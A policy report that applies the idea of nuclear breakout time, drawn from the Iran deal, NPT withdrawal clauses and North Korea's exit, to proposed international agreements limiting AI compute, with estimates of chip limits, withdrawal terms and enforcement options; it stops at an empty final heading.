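On December 3, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, set dates for carrying out a separate accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor their models' safety. A revised bill in Congress would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech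 Policy Roundup* (2026).

The government would need many more testers to run a licensing system. The Commerce Department's center for assessing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center also has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

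The administration finished its framework for testing models in August but has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article from October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. An agreement like MIRI's would depend on the second answer, because it would require Chinese inspectors to examine American models. A directive like the one in June would require a developer to keep those inspectors out because they are foreign nationals.

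## How fast a state could reach the prohibited capability

Inspection is of little use if a state can complete a violation before anyone responds. Breakout time, the time a state needs to reach the prohibited capability, matters for secret violations as well as open ones because it determines how quickly inspectors must detect a secret violation. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran around breakout time.

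### Breakout time for a nuclear weapon

Breakout time usually means the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on how much uranium the bomb takes, how enriched the starting material is, and how fast the state's centrifuges can enrich it.

Engineers count that work in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort of sorting uranium-235 from uranium-238. Making P kilograms of product from F kilograms of feed, with T kilograms of waste left over, takes

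SWU = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 in the product, waste or feed. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren (2026) works through cases that start from natural uranium and leave 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 percent, suitable for a power reactor, takes 7.3 SWU to produce, and a kilogram enriched to 93 percent takes 202.

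Breakout time is the enrichment work still to do divided by the work the centrifuges do in a year. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes a bomb with 16 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in its core and a 20 percent loss during processing. Producing enough material for it from natural uranium takes about 4,000 separative work units (SWU). Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, averaged 0.79 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would need a year. If Iran started with uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, only 955 SWU would remain, and the same machines would finish in 2.9 months.

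| IR-1 centrifuges running | From natural uranium | From 3.5 percent uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104 (the deal's limit on installed machines) | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 (the deal's limit on machines enriching uranium) | 12 months | 2.9 months |

Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, made different assumptions in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015). He assumed that a bomb would require the IAEA's significant quantity, which takes about 5,000 SWU to produce, and that each IR-1 centrifuge would provide a full SWU a year. For 9,000 centrifuges starting with natural uranium, he estimated six to seven months. This is almost the same answer because his larger material requirement roughly offsets his higher figure for centrifuge output.

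### How the Iran deal reached one year

American negotiators had instructions to push Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Iran then had about 19,000 centrifuges and 12,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it at nearly 20 percent. The deal, the JCPOA, let Iran enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and keep 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium as uranium gas.

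The one-year breakout time depended on limiting Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. With plenty of that uranium, 5,060 centrifuges would have needed less than three months, as the table shows. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who call such uranium "stored enrichment work". By the Wisconsin Project's figures, one bomb takes 1,053 kilograms of the 3.5 percent gas, so the permitted 300 kilograms would have supplied less than a third of a bomb. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. Breakout would then have taken about nine months for the Wisconsin Project's 16-kilogram core and about twelve and a half months for a significant quantity, so "one year" was a fair but imprecise description.

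The other limits kept Iran from getting around the caps on its stockpile and its number of centrifuges. The cap on enrichment level kept it from storing more enrichment work in each kilogram of uranium. The restriction to IR-1s kept it from replacing them with IR-2m centrifuges, which Heinonen rates at 5 SWU a year each. With 5,060 IR-2ms, Iran could have done a year's worth of the IR-1s' work in about two months.

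The one-year breakout time was also temporary. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), Iran could expand centrifuge manufacturing after eight years and install more advanced machines from year 11. After year 13, it apparently faced no restrictions on deploying some of them. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* treats a four-week breakout time as a weapons capability and examines when Iran might reach it without breaking the rules.

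### From enough material to a usable weapon

A state with enough enriched uranium gas for a bomb must still turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the explosives around it and fit the weapon to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that these steps would take several months or longer. It adds that Iran was very unlikely to leave the NPT for a single weapon, and that building several would have taken more material and time.

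The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that when the deal was concluded, American intelligence agencies estimated that these further steps would take about a year. They assumed Iran could work on them while it enriched the uranium, so the total was still about one year. After the deal broke down and Iran expanded its program, the estimated time to make the uranium fell more than the time to build a weapon. In March 2023, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a weapon to take several months. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran probably needed less than a week to make enough uranium for one bomb.

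The one-year figure covered only declared plants, although American agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time was useful for quantifying negotiating goals, which is a more modest claim than predicting when Iran would have a bomb.

Heinonen divides breakout time into detection time and action time, so only part of it is available for a response. He expected the IAEA to notice an open violation within about two weeks, and its board to need another week or two. If Iran concealed the violation, laboratory results from environmental samples would take at least two months, and follow-up samples and discussions with Iran would take at least another month.

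### The AI version of the calculation

A similar estimate for AI divides the compute needed by the speed of the chips a state can use, and adds the time for everything else:

Breakout time = P + C / (a × N × s × u)

C is the training compute that the prohibited capability would require with today's methods, and *a* is the factor by which algorithms have improved since. N is the number of usable chips, s is the speed of each chip (again 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100), and u is their utilization (again 40 percent). P covers research, data collection, connecting the chips, and turning a trained model into a system that can do the job. Some of this can overlap with training, as weapon assembly can with enrichment, so the sum is closer to an upper limit.

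Nobody knows the true value of C, so the next table uses 10²⁷ FLOP as an illustration. The table leaves out P, and its last two columns assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use.

| H100-equivalents | Run starts today | Run starts in one year | Run starts in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 11 days |
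| 10,000 | 8 years | 2.6 years | 107 days |

The eight years in the bottom row overstate the time needed, because a state with 10,000 chips could finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before it starts training. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, the state could wait about two years, train for eleven months, and finish in just under three years. Inspectors might also fail to find a site of about 10,000 chips.

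With a million chips, training would be so short that P would make up most of the breakout time. This would make breakout time hard for inspectors to estimate, because they can count chips much as they count centrifuges but have no comparable measure of a research team's progress. P would probably be short for a state with a leading AI company, since such companies routinely prepare larger training runs. A government that left an agreement openly could also order its companies to pool their chips. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that an American national project could bring forward the growth in training compute by two years.

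### Progress that continues during a pause

Existing models already help researchers develop the next ones, which could shorten both P and the training run. Scher and colleagues warn that an AI able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms fast enough to offset hardware limits. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

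Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower who agree to stop improving their models while their stocks of chips keep growing. The follower is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's work. If it secretly resumed research on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. But compute doubles every six months in the model, so a follower that waited a year before cheating would need only 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would need 5.7. If inspectors took ten months to detect a violation, they would detect one that began on the first day before the follower caught up, but not one that began a year later.

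Even on the first day of an agreement, a follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would take 4.4 months to catch up. This is a problem for an agreement between close rivals.

Gan chose these inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the trend is more informative than the dates. The model also measures how long the follower takes to catch up, which may not decide the outcome. In one run, the follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first.

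Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint US-China slowdown, would let compute grow far more. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's stock would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a burst of AI-driven AI research about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, progress that would once have taken a year could take two weeks, or less than a day if the deal failed in 2040, which is too fast for any inspectorate modeled on the IAEA to respond.

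### A proposal to set AI limits by breakout time

In September 2026, shortly before the summit in Washington, an online essay proposed applying the Iran deal's method to AI. The essay's author would first choose a breakout time and then set limits on compute or capability low enough to achieve it, whereas most proposals set those limits directly. The author suggests a breakout time of at least two to three years, measured from the best permitted models to AI that could improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack.

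The author prefers a three-year target to a one-year target as a safety margin, because AI progress is hard to predict. A one-year target could turn out to give only four months, whereas the same proportional error would still leave a year with a three-year target, which is roughly what the author thinks slow-moving institutions need to react.

An agreement could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips, permitting only weaker models, or deleting the weights of the strongest existing ones. These measures can substitute for one another, so a stricter limit on chips might allow a more capable model to stay in use. The author thinks AI may be only a year or two from full self-improvement and therefore favors deleting some of the leading models of 2026, including GPT-6. A state could still start from the best models whose weights are already public, which the author estimates are six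 to eight months behind the leading ones. If someone published a much more efficient training method, the supervising authority could respond by withdrawing permission for the most capable models.

The essay argues that AI needs a wider margin than uranium because AI progress accelerates, whereas enrichment proceeds at a steady rate. Enrichment is steady from one bomb to the next, since a second bomb's worth of uranium takes as much work as the first and owning one bomb does not help a state build another. But enriching a given batch gets easier as it goes along.

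*The Uranium Enrichment Process* (Katz, 2023) counts atoms to show why most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes early. Natural uranium has 993 atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235. Removing 860 of the 993 raises the share of uranium-235 to 5 percent. Removing another 105 raises it to 20 percent, another 23 to nearly 60 percent, and another 4 to about 90 percent. Holdren calculates that uranium at 5 percent has already had 71 percent of the work needed for a bomb, and uranium at 60 percent has had 97 percent. Starting from 60 percent, enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes another 110 to 140 separative work units, which the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed by the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could have done in less than two weeks.

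Nuclear breakout therefore accelerates too, and the Iran deal capped enrichment far below weapons grade partly for this reason. The essay's recommendation still holds after this correction, because it would also set the limit well below the dangerous level. But richer feed only reduces the work left for a centrifuge without making it run faster, while a more capable AI model also speeds up the people doing the remaining work. The two cases also differ in that anyone can calculate how much work remains for uranium.

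That last difference is the main obstacle to the proposal. American and Iranian negotiators could argue about the performance of an IR-1 centrifuge, but they agreed on the physics. American and Chinese negotiators would have to agree on C and P with no accepted way of estimating either. They might still settle on a conventional figure, as the IAEA did with the significant quantity, and use it to compare packages of limits, but it would be unwise to treat that figure as their actual warning time.

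### Which limits a state could undo quickly

A limit lengthens breakout time only by the time a state needs to reverse it. Iran dismantled thousands of centrifuges under the deal but did not have to destroy them. The head of Iran's nuclear program warned that the country could put them all back into operation within 45 days, which a Belfer Center policy brief described as plausible. The table gives rough equivalents for AI.

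| Limit | How a state could undo it | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips powered off | Restore the power and restart the cluster | Hours to days |
| Chips under joint custody | Seize the building or defeat the locks | Days, unless the other side disables the chips first |
| Chips destroyed | Make or buy replacements | Months if chip factories keep running, years if they do not |
| Weights deleted | Use a hidden copy, or train the model again | Minutes with a copy; 29 days on 100,000 H100s for a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP |

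Switching chips off is easy to do and to verify, but it adds almost nothing to the breakout time. A broken seal on the power supply would show inspectors that the state had begun its breakout, but only if they were monitoring the seal.

Plan A proposes joint custody of new data centers. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the plan, explains that each rival would control off switches for the other's new data centers, or each would build them in third countries where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. The aim is to return both sides to the chips they had before the deal. This could add a great deal of time, but only if the other side acts quickly. Forethought warns that a state could secretly disable the off switches, prepare to defend the data centers, and copy out its weights and methods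 before it lost the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if even a short breach could be decisive, an agreement that only detects violations becomes unstable. In that case, chips that block prohibited work would be safer than chips that only report it.

Destroying chips is the hardest of these steps to reverse, although this depends on whether the chip factories survive. If the world's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, factories working at their current rate could replace the entire stock in about nine months. Forethought concludes that the factories would also have to be destroyed, which makes the step far more expensive.

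Nobody can prove that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted. Even without a copy, a developer that kept its chips, data and staff could repeat the training run, probably with fewer mistakes. Deletion would delay the developer much longer if chips were also scarce, just as each limit in the Iran deal was much more effective in combination with others. With 10,000 H100s, the retraining in the table would take 289 days.

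Limits cannot remove what people have learned. State Department officials judged that if Iran had returned to the deal's limits, its breakout time would have been less than a year, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Recent Irreversible Nuclear Advances* reached a similar conclusion. Better training methods are the AI equivalent, and they spread more easily. In Gan's model, halving how fast the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. That comparison favors keeping methods secret, but it rests on the assumption that the follower gets most of its progress from the leader.

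Forethought leans toward limiting hardware first. Governments that begin by stopping the growth in compute can allow more chips later, but if they let compute grow first, they would have to persuade the owners of enormously valuable data centers to give them up. Forethought acknowledges that progress through algorithms may be less safe and more likely to leak to secret projects.

### Why a large civilian industry keeps breakout time short

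Iran could accept a one-year breakout time partly because it had little civilian use for its own enriched uranium, since Russia supplied the fuel for its only power reactor. The Wisconsin Project calculates that Iran would have needed about 126,500 IR-1 centrifuges to make that fuel itself, and that the same machines could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for about 25 bombs a year. Holdren estimates that fueling a large reactor takes 146,000 SWU a year. A state could build a plant to fuel just one such reactor, comply fully with the NPT, and still be able to do the 5,000 SWU for a significant quantity, enough material for a bomb, in 12 or 13 days.

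The leading AI powers are in a similar position on a much larger scale. The chips in China, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's estimate, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 16 days if they all worked on one training run. In practice it would take longer, because the chips are spread among many owners and buildings, but a government would need only about half of them to finish in a month. American companies own many times more chips than there are in China. Nearly all of these chips could be declared, inspected and serving customers until the day a government decided to use them for a prohibited training run.

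*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes nuclear latency as a spectrum that includes skills as well as technology. A commercial AI industry supplies both, since the engineers who run a large service know much of what a prohibited training run would require.

Meeting the two-to-three-year target would require drastic cuts to the present stock of AI chips. If C is the illustrative 10²⁷ FLOP and a state needs no time to prepare, a breakout time of two and a half years would limit each state to about 32,000 H100-equivalents. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the state timed its training run to benefit, the limit would be about 15,000. The world has more than 20 million. The limit would rise in proportion to C, but C would have to be roughly 30 to 60 times larger before China could keep even half of its present stock, and hundreds of times larger before the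 United States could.

Governments that wanted both a large AI industry and a long breakout time would need something like Iran's arrangement with Russia, in which the customer receives the product and someone else controls the plant that makes it. People could keep using AI services from data centers that their own government could not seize. Small countries already rent much of their computing power from abroad, but for the United States and China, this arrangement would give a rival power over a large part of their economies.

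## Withdrawing from an agreement and how other states can respond

A state that openly leaves an agreement doesn't need to conceal its plans, so the outcome depends on what other governments do between its announcement and its first prohibited training run. North Korea's use of the NPT's withdrawal clause provides some evidence of how governments respond.

### Article X of the NPT

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The member must give three months' notice to all other members and the UN Security Council, and must state what those events were (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Text of the Treaty*).

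The wording seems to leave the decision entirely to the departing state, but Bunn and Rhinelander dispute this reading in their 2005 article *NPT Withdrawal*. They point out that most of the clause comes from the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which required notice only to the other parties. In 1967, the American and Soviet negotiators of the NPT added the Security Council as a recipient and required a statement of reasons. Brazil complained that these additions limited the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed, but justified them by citing the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council may delay, attach conditions to or forbid a withdrawal that could threaten peace, even after the three months are over.

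The UN Security Council's power to act on a withdrawal comes from the UN Charter and would exist without Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X adds a requirement that the withdrawing state give three months' notice and a reason that other governments can examine. Any of the Council's five permanent members can still veto action.

### North Korea's two announcements

On March 12, 1993, soon after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It cited a joint US-South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand, which it said relied on fabricated American intelligence. Most members of the Security Council were ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China opposed this, so the Council's resolution only called on North Korea to admit inspectors. North Korea refused. After talks with the United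 States, it suspended its notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

The next year, while the United States was preparing to attack North Korea's reactor and plutonium plant, former president Jimmy Carter met Kim Il Sung and reported that North Korea was willing to negotiate. The resulting Agreed Framework froze the plutonium program for nearly a decade.

North Korea announced on January 10, 2003, that it would leave the NPT the next day, after American officials said it had admitted to enriching uranium. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. A new notice period would have ended on April 10. The Security Council discussed the matter on April 9, but RFE/RL (2003) reported that China and Russia opposed an American request for a statement condemning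 North Korea. The Acronym Institute described the deadline as passing with little diplomatic reaction.

The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and adopted more after a second test in 2009, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). Inspectors returned in 2007 to oversee another freeze, but North Korea asked them to leave in 2009. By November 2021, it had carried out six tests and had an estimated 40 to 50 warheads, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The UN still does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, though this has made little practical difference.

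*North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in April 2003, warned that other members might also withdraw. None has, perhaps because most do not want nuclear weapons and benefit from their neighbors' restraint. Members of an AI agreement might be more tempted to leave, since advanced AI would have commercial as well as military value.

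### Proposals for tougher exit terms

Bunn and Rhinelander describe several proposals that followed. France argued in 2004 that a state that withdraws should remain responsible for violations it committed as a member, and should return the nuclear materials, facilities and technology that others had supplied. Germany wanted to keep everything a state had acquired through its membership under IAEA safeguards forever, and to bar a state from leaving while it was in violation.

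Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton proposed keeping safeguards on all the nuclear material and facilities a state had when it left the NPT, including any it had built itself. They also wanted the Security Council to declare in advance that leaving the treaty to make weapons from that material or those facilities would be a threat to peace.

In 2009, the Council adopted some of these ideas in Resolution 1887. The Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it withdrew, promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand their equipment back.

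North Korea would have lost little by returning foreign equipment. It made its plutonium in a reactor copied from a public British design, and it probably fueled the reactor largely with uranium from its own mines. The Stanford-Princeton rule would have covered that reactor, but someone would still have had to enforce the rule.

### Withdrawal clauses in AI treaty drafts

MIRI's draft treaty repeats the NPT's "extraordinary events" wording but requires 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues explain that during that year, the departing state must help certify that it will be unable to train or deploy prohibited systems after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. *Article XV* of an earlier version, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, would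 have the treaty's inspectorate supervise this process. The later draft also involves the United States and China directly.

A state that wants to train a prohibited model has almost no reason to follow the withdrawal procedure, because it would lose the chips it needs and most of its commercial AI industry. It would do better to stay in the agreement and cheat, or to stop cooperating without notice. The procedure suits only a state that has few chips and objects to the agreement for another reason, such as the cost of inspections.

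Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea. In their draft, they therefore let members use force against a former member that pursues superintelligence, and tell departing states that cooperating would help them avoid this. The clause would also put a state that kept its chips in breach of the agreement, even if it had given proper notice.

For governments that want stronger barriers, Scher and colleagues suggest mutual off switches or data centers in third countries, much as Plan A does. They add that new chips could require licenses from several countries to keep working.

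### Finke's survey of exit clauses

In July 2026, Finke compared the exit clauses of eight agreements or groups of related agreements on arms and the environment. The table lists several of them alongside the two AI proposals. Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty sets it at three.

| Agreement | Notice | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
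| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| New START, on US and Russian nuclear arms | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, extended if the state is at war | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | Japan |
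| MIRI's draft AI treaty | 12 months | Not in force |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | Not in force |

None of the existing treaties sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Finke thinks an AI agreement should set such conditions, because a permanent limit on compute could deprive members of large economic benefits. He calls them "relaxation conditions", since meeting one would raise the compute limit. He judges each condition by how accurately it reflects the danger, how easily members could verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties provide a precedent.

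A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. Companies could also spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. Progress in safety research reflects the danger better, though members would argue about how much progress was enough. A period without AI accidents would be easier to verify, but a government that wanted to prolong the agreement could cause an accident. A good record under the limits might also be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

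Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A reluctant member would therefore have considerable power, because it could wait out the five years and then refuse both the conditions and the extension.

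Members could also leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data center. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction started could resume training by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

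Finke's notice period therefore protects the state that leaves, whereas MIRI's gives the remaining members time to respond. Neither gives much warning if the departing state starts training immediately. At 40 percent utilization, a state would need about 79,000 H100s to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP within MIRI's 12 months, or about 240,000 to complete it within Finke's four months. The same run would take 16 days on the chips already in China.

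If the withdrawing state kept to the limits and admitted inspectors until its notice expired, other states would have the notice period plus the breakout time to respond. For China, that would be about four and a half months under Finke's clause. China could collect data and connect its chips during the notice period, so it could begin training on the day it left.

### What suppliers can take back

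Suppliers can withdraw services more easily than goods. The table gives rough estimates for AI.

| What the state obtained | What suppliers can do | When the effect would be felt |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power or models on foreign servers | Close the accounts | Within hours |
| Chips on its own territory | Stop renewing their licenses, if they have locks; otherwise ask for them back | Soon with locks, probably never without them |
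| Repairs, spare parts and software updates | Stop providing them | Over months or years |
| Deliveries of new chips | Impose an embargo | Over months or years |
| Model weights and training methods | Nothing reliable | Never |

A provider can cut off access to a model the same day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but it cannot take back an open model that a customer has downloaded. Stopping repairs works too slowly to reliably prevent a large training run, which takes only a few weeks or months, and a state can take spare parts from broken machines.

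Small countries that rent most of their computing power would lose the most by leaving an agreement. China would lose less because it has its own chips, about half of them supplied by Chinese companies. North Korea was similarly hard to pressure because it had its own uranium and reactor.

### From consultation to sanctions

MIRI's draft treaty starts with consultation. A member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is inadequate, the treaty's executive council can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also approve a challenge inspection, but only by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory.

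The IAEA usually takes much longer. Its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025 because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts that the board put off reporting the breach to the Security Council three times before doing so in September 2026. The Council can adopt binding measures only with nine votes in favor and no veto. Russia and China, which can both veto such measures, voted against the referral, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

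Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the NPT's 2026 review conference also failed, mainly because members could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's violations. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving future reviews.

The 2015 Iran deal kept permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their vetoes to block the return of sanctions. If a participant reported a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. An AI agreement could use the same mechanism, but it would have to specify the penalties in advance, and the United States and China would have to accept penalties they could not veto.

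The United States was the first government to leave the Iran deal, when President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then exceeded them step by step and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021. When the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions in 2020, most of the Security Council held that it had lost that right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants, started the process of restoring them in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran rejects the legal basis for their return, according to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*.

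The earlier sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal, but it came nearly nine years after the first UN sanctions, and Iran installed thousands of centrifuges in the meantime. By NIAC's account, the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. In July 2006, the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. It imposed the first sanctions that December and expanded them in 2007, 2008 and 2010. American sanctions on foreign companies that traded with Iran made its economic isolation much worse.

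A chip embargo would be similarly slow to affect a state that already has enough chips for a prohibited training run. It would do more to limit the state's progress after that run, because the state would eventually need new chips to keep up with its rivals. Other governments would also have to stop data centers abroad from renting chips to the state's companies.

### Sabotage and military strikes

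Governments have also tried to slow Iran's program through sabotage. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010 by changing their speed. Iran replaced the machines and kept expanding the plant. A similar attack on a training run could corrupt the results or damage the cooling equipment, but a developer with good backups could restart from an earlier checkpoint.

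Under MIRI's draft agreement, members could launch cyberattacks, seize chips, or carry out air strikes on data centers in response to "credible evidence" of work on superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans, or an appeal to the Security Council. A state that used force would have to identify its targets publicly and say what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or try to change the other state's government, and the remaining members would promise not to retaliate.

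Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This stretches the article, which refers to self-defense after an armed attack, because training a model is not an armed attack. The executive council would also review the action only afterward, so the attacking state would judge the evidence on its own.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, the day after the IAEA board's finding, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three operating enrichment plants, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The American government claimed the strikes had set the program back by up to two years. A second war began on February 28, 2026. The most intense fighting eased in April, but there was still no agreement by November.

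The attacks reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium but also left inspectors unsure what the country had. Before June 2025, inspectors carried out inspections almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 they still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. The more enriched stock alone contains over ten significant quantities. The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of that stock remain at one site but cannot check.

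A large data center would be an easier target than an enrichment plant under a mountain, since its transformers and cooling equipment stand in the open. But the owner might move chips out before the attack, leaving inspectors unable to account for them, as has happened with Iran's enriched uranium. Copies of the models could also survive on computers elsewhere.

### Iran's halfway exit

Iran remains a member of the NPT, but in July 2025 it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In TRT World's *After suspending cooperation with IAEA, what's next for Iran*, one academic described this as "a softer version of withdrawal". Iran and the IAEA reached a preliminary agreement in Cairo that September to resume inspections. Iran canceled it in November, after UN sanctions had returned and the IAEA board had demanded access, according to Newsmax's *Iran Backs Out of Deal Allowing Nuclear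 Inspections* (2025). In the three months before the IAEA's report of November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

Iran's government argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Its mission in Vienna added that information from inspectors could help an attacker choose targets. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) reported that in late 2026 the head of Iran's nuclear agency said the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it had condemned the attacks. The editorial replies that nothing in the NPT makes inspections depend on such a condemnation.

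That is legally correct, and Iran had little civilian use for uranium enriched to 60 percent. But a state is less likely to reveal where its equipment is if it expects a rival to bomb the site. Rewards for informants can also damage trust in inspectors. After the State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran complained that the money might tempt IAEA staff to spy for Washington. An AI agreement that combined inspections, paid whistleblowers and a right to bomb data centers would raise the same suspicions.

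Iran could still formally withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on November 1 that Iran was a member and upheld its commitments, but *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) describes growing support for leaving among officials and members of parliament. On November 23, the head of parliament's national security committee said withdrawal bills were ready and needed only a decision by the state, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

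Iran has little reason to hurry to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because it already keeps inspectors out of its most important sites without having given the three months' notice that withdrawal requires. An AI agreement could close this gap by treating a long refusal of access as a withdrawal. Breakout times are measured in weeks, so a refusal of only a few days could count as long.

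### Mutual assured AI malfunction

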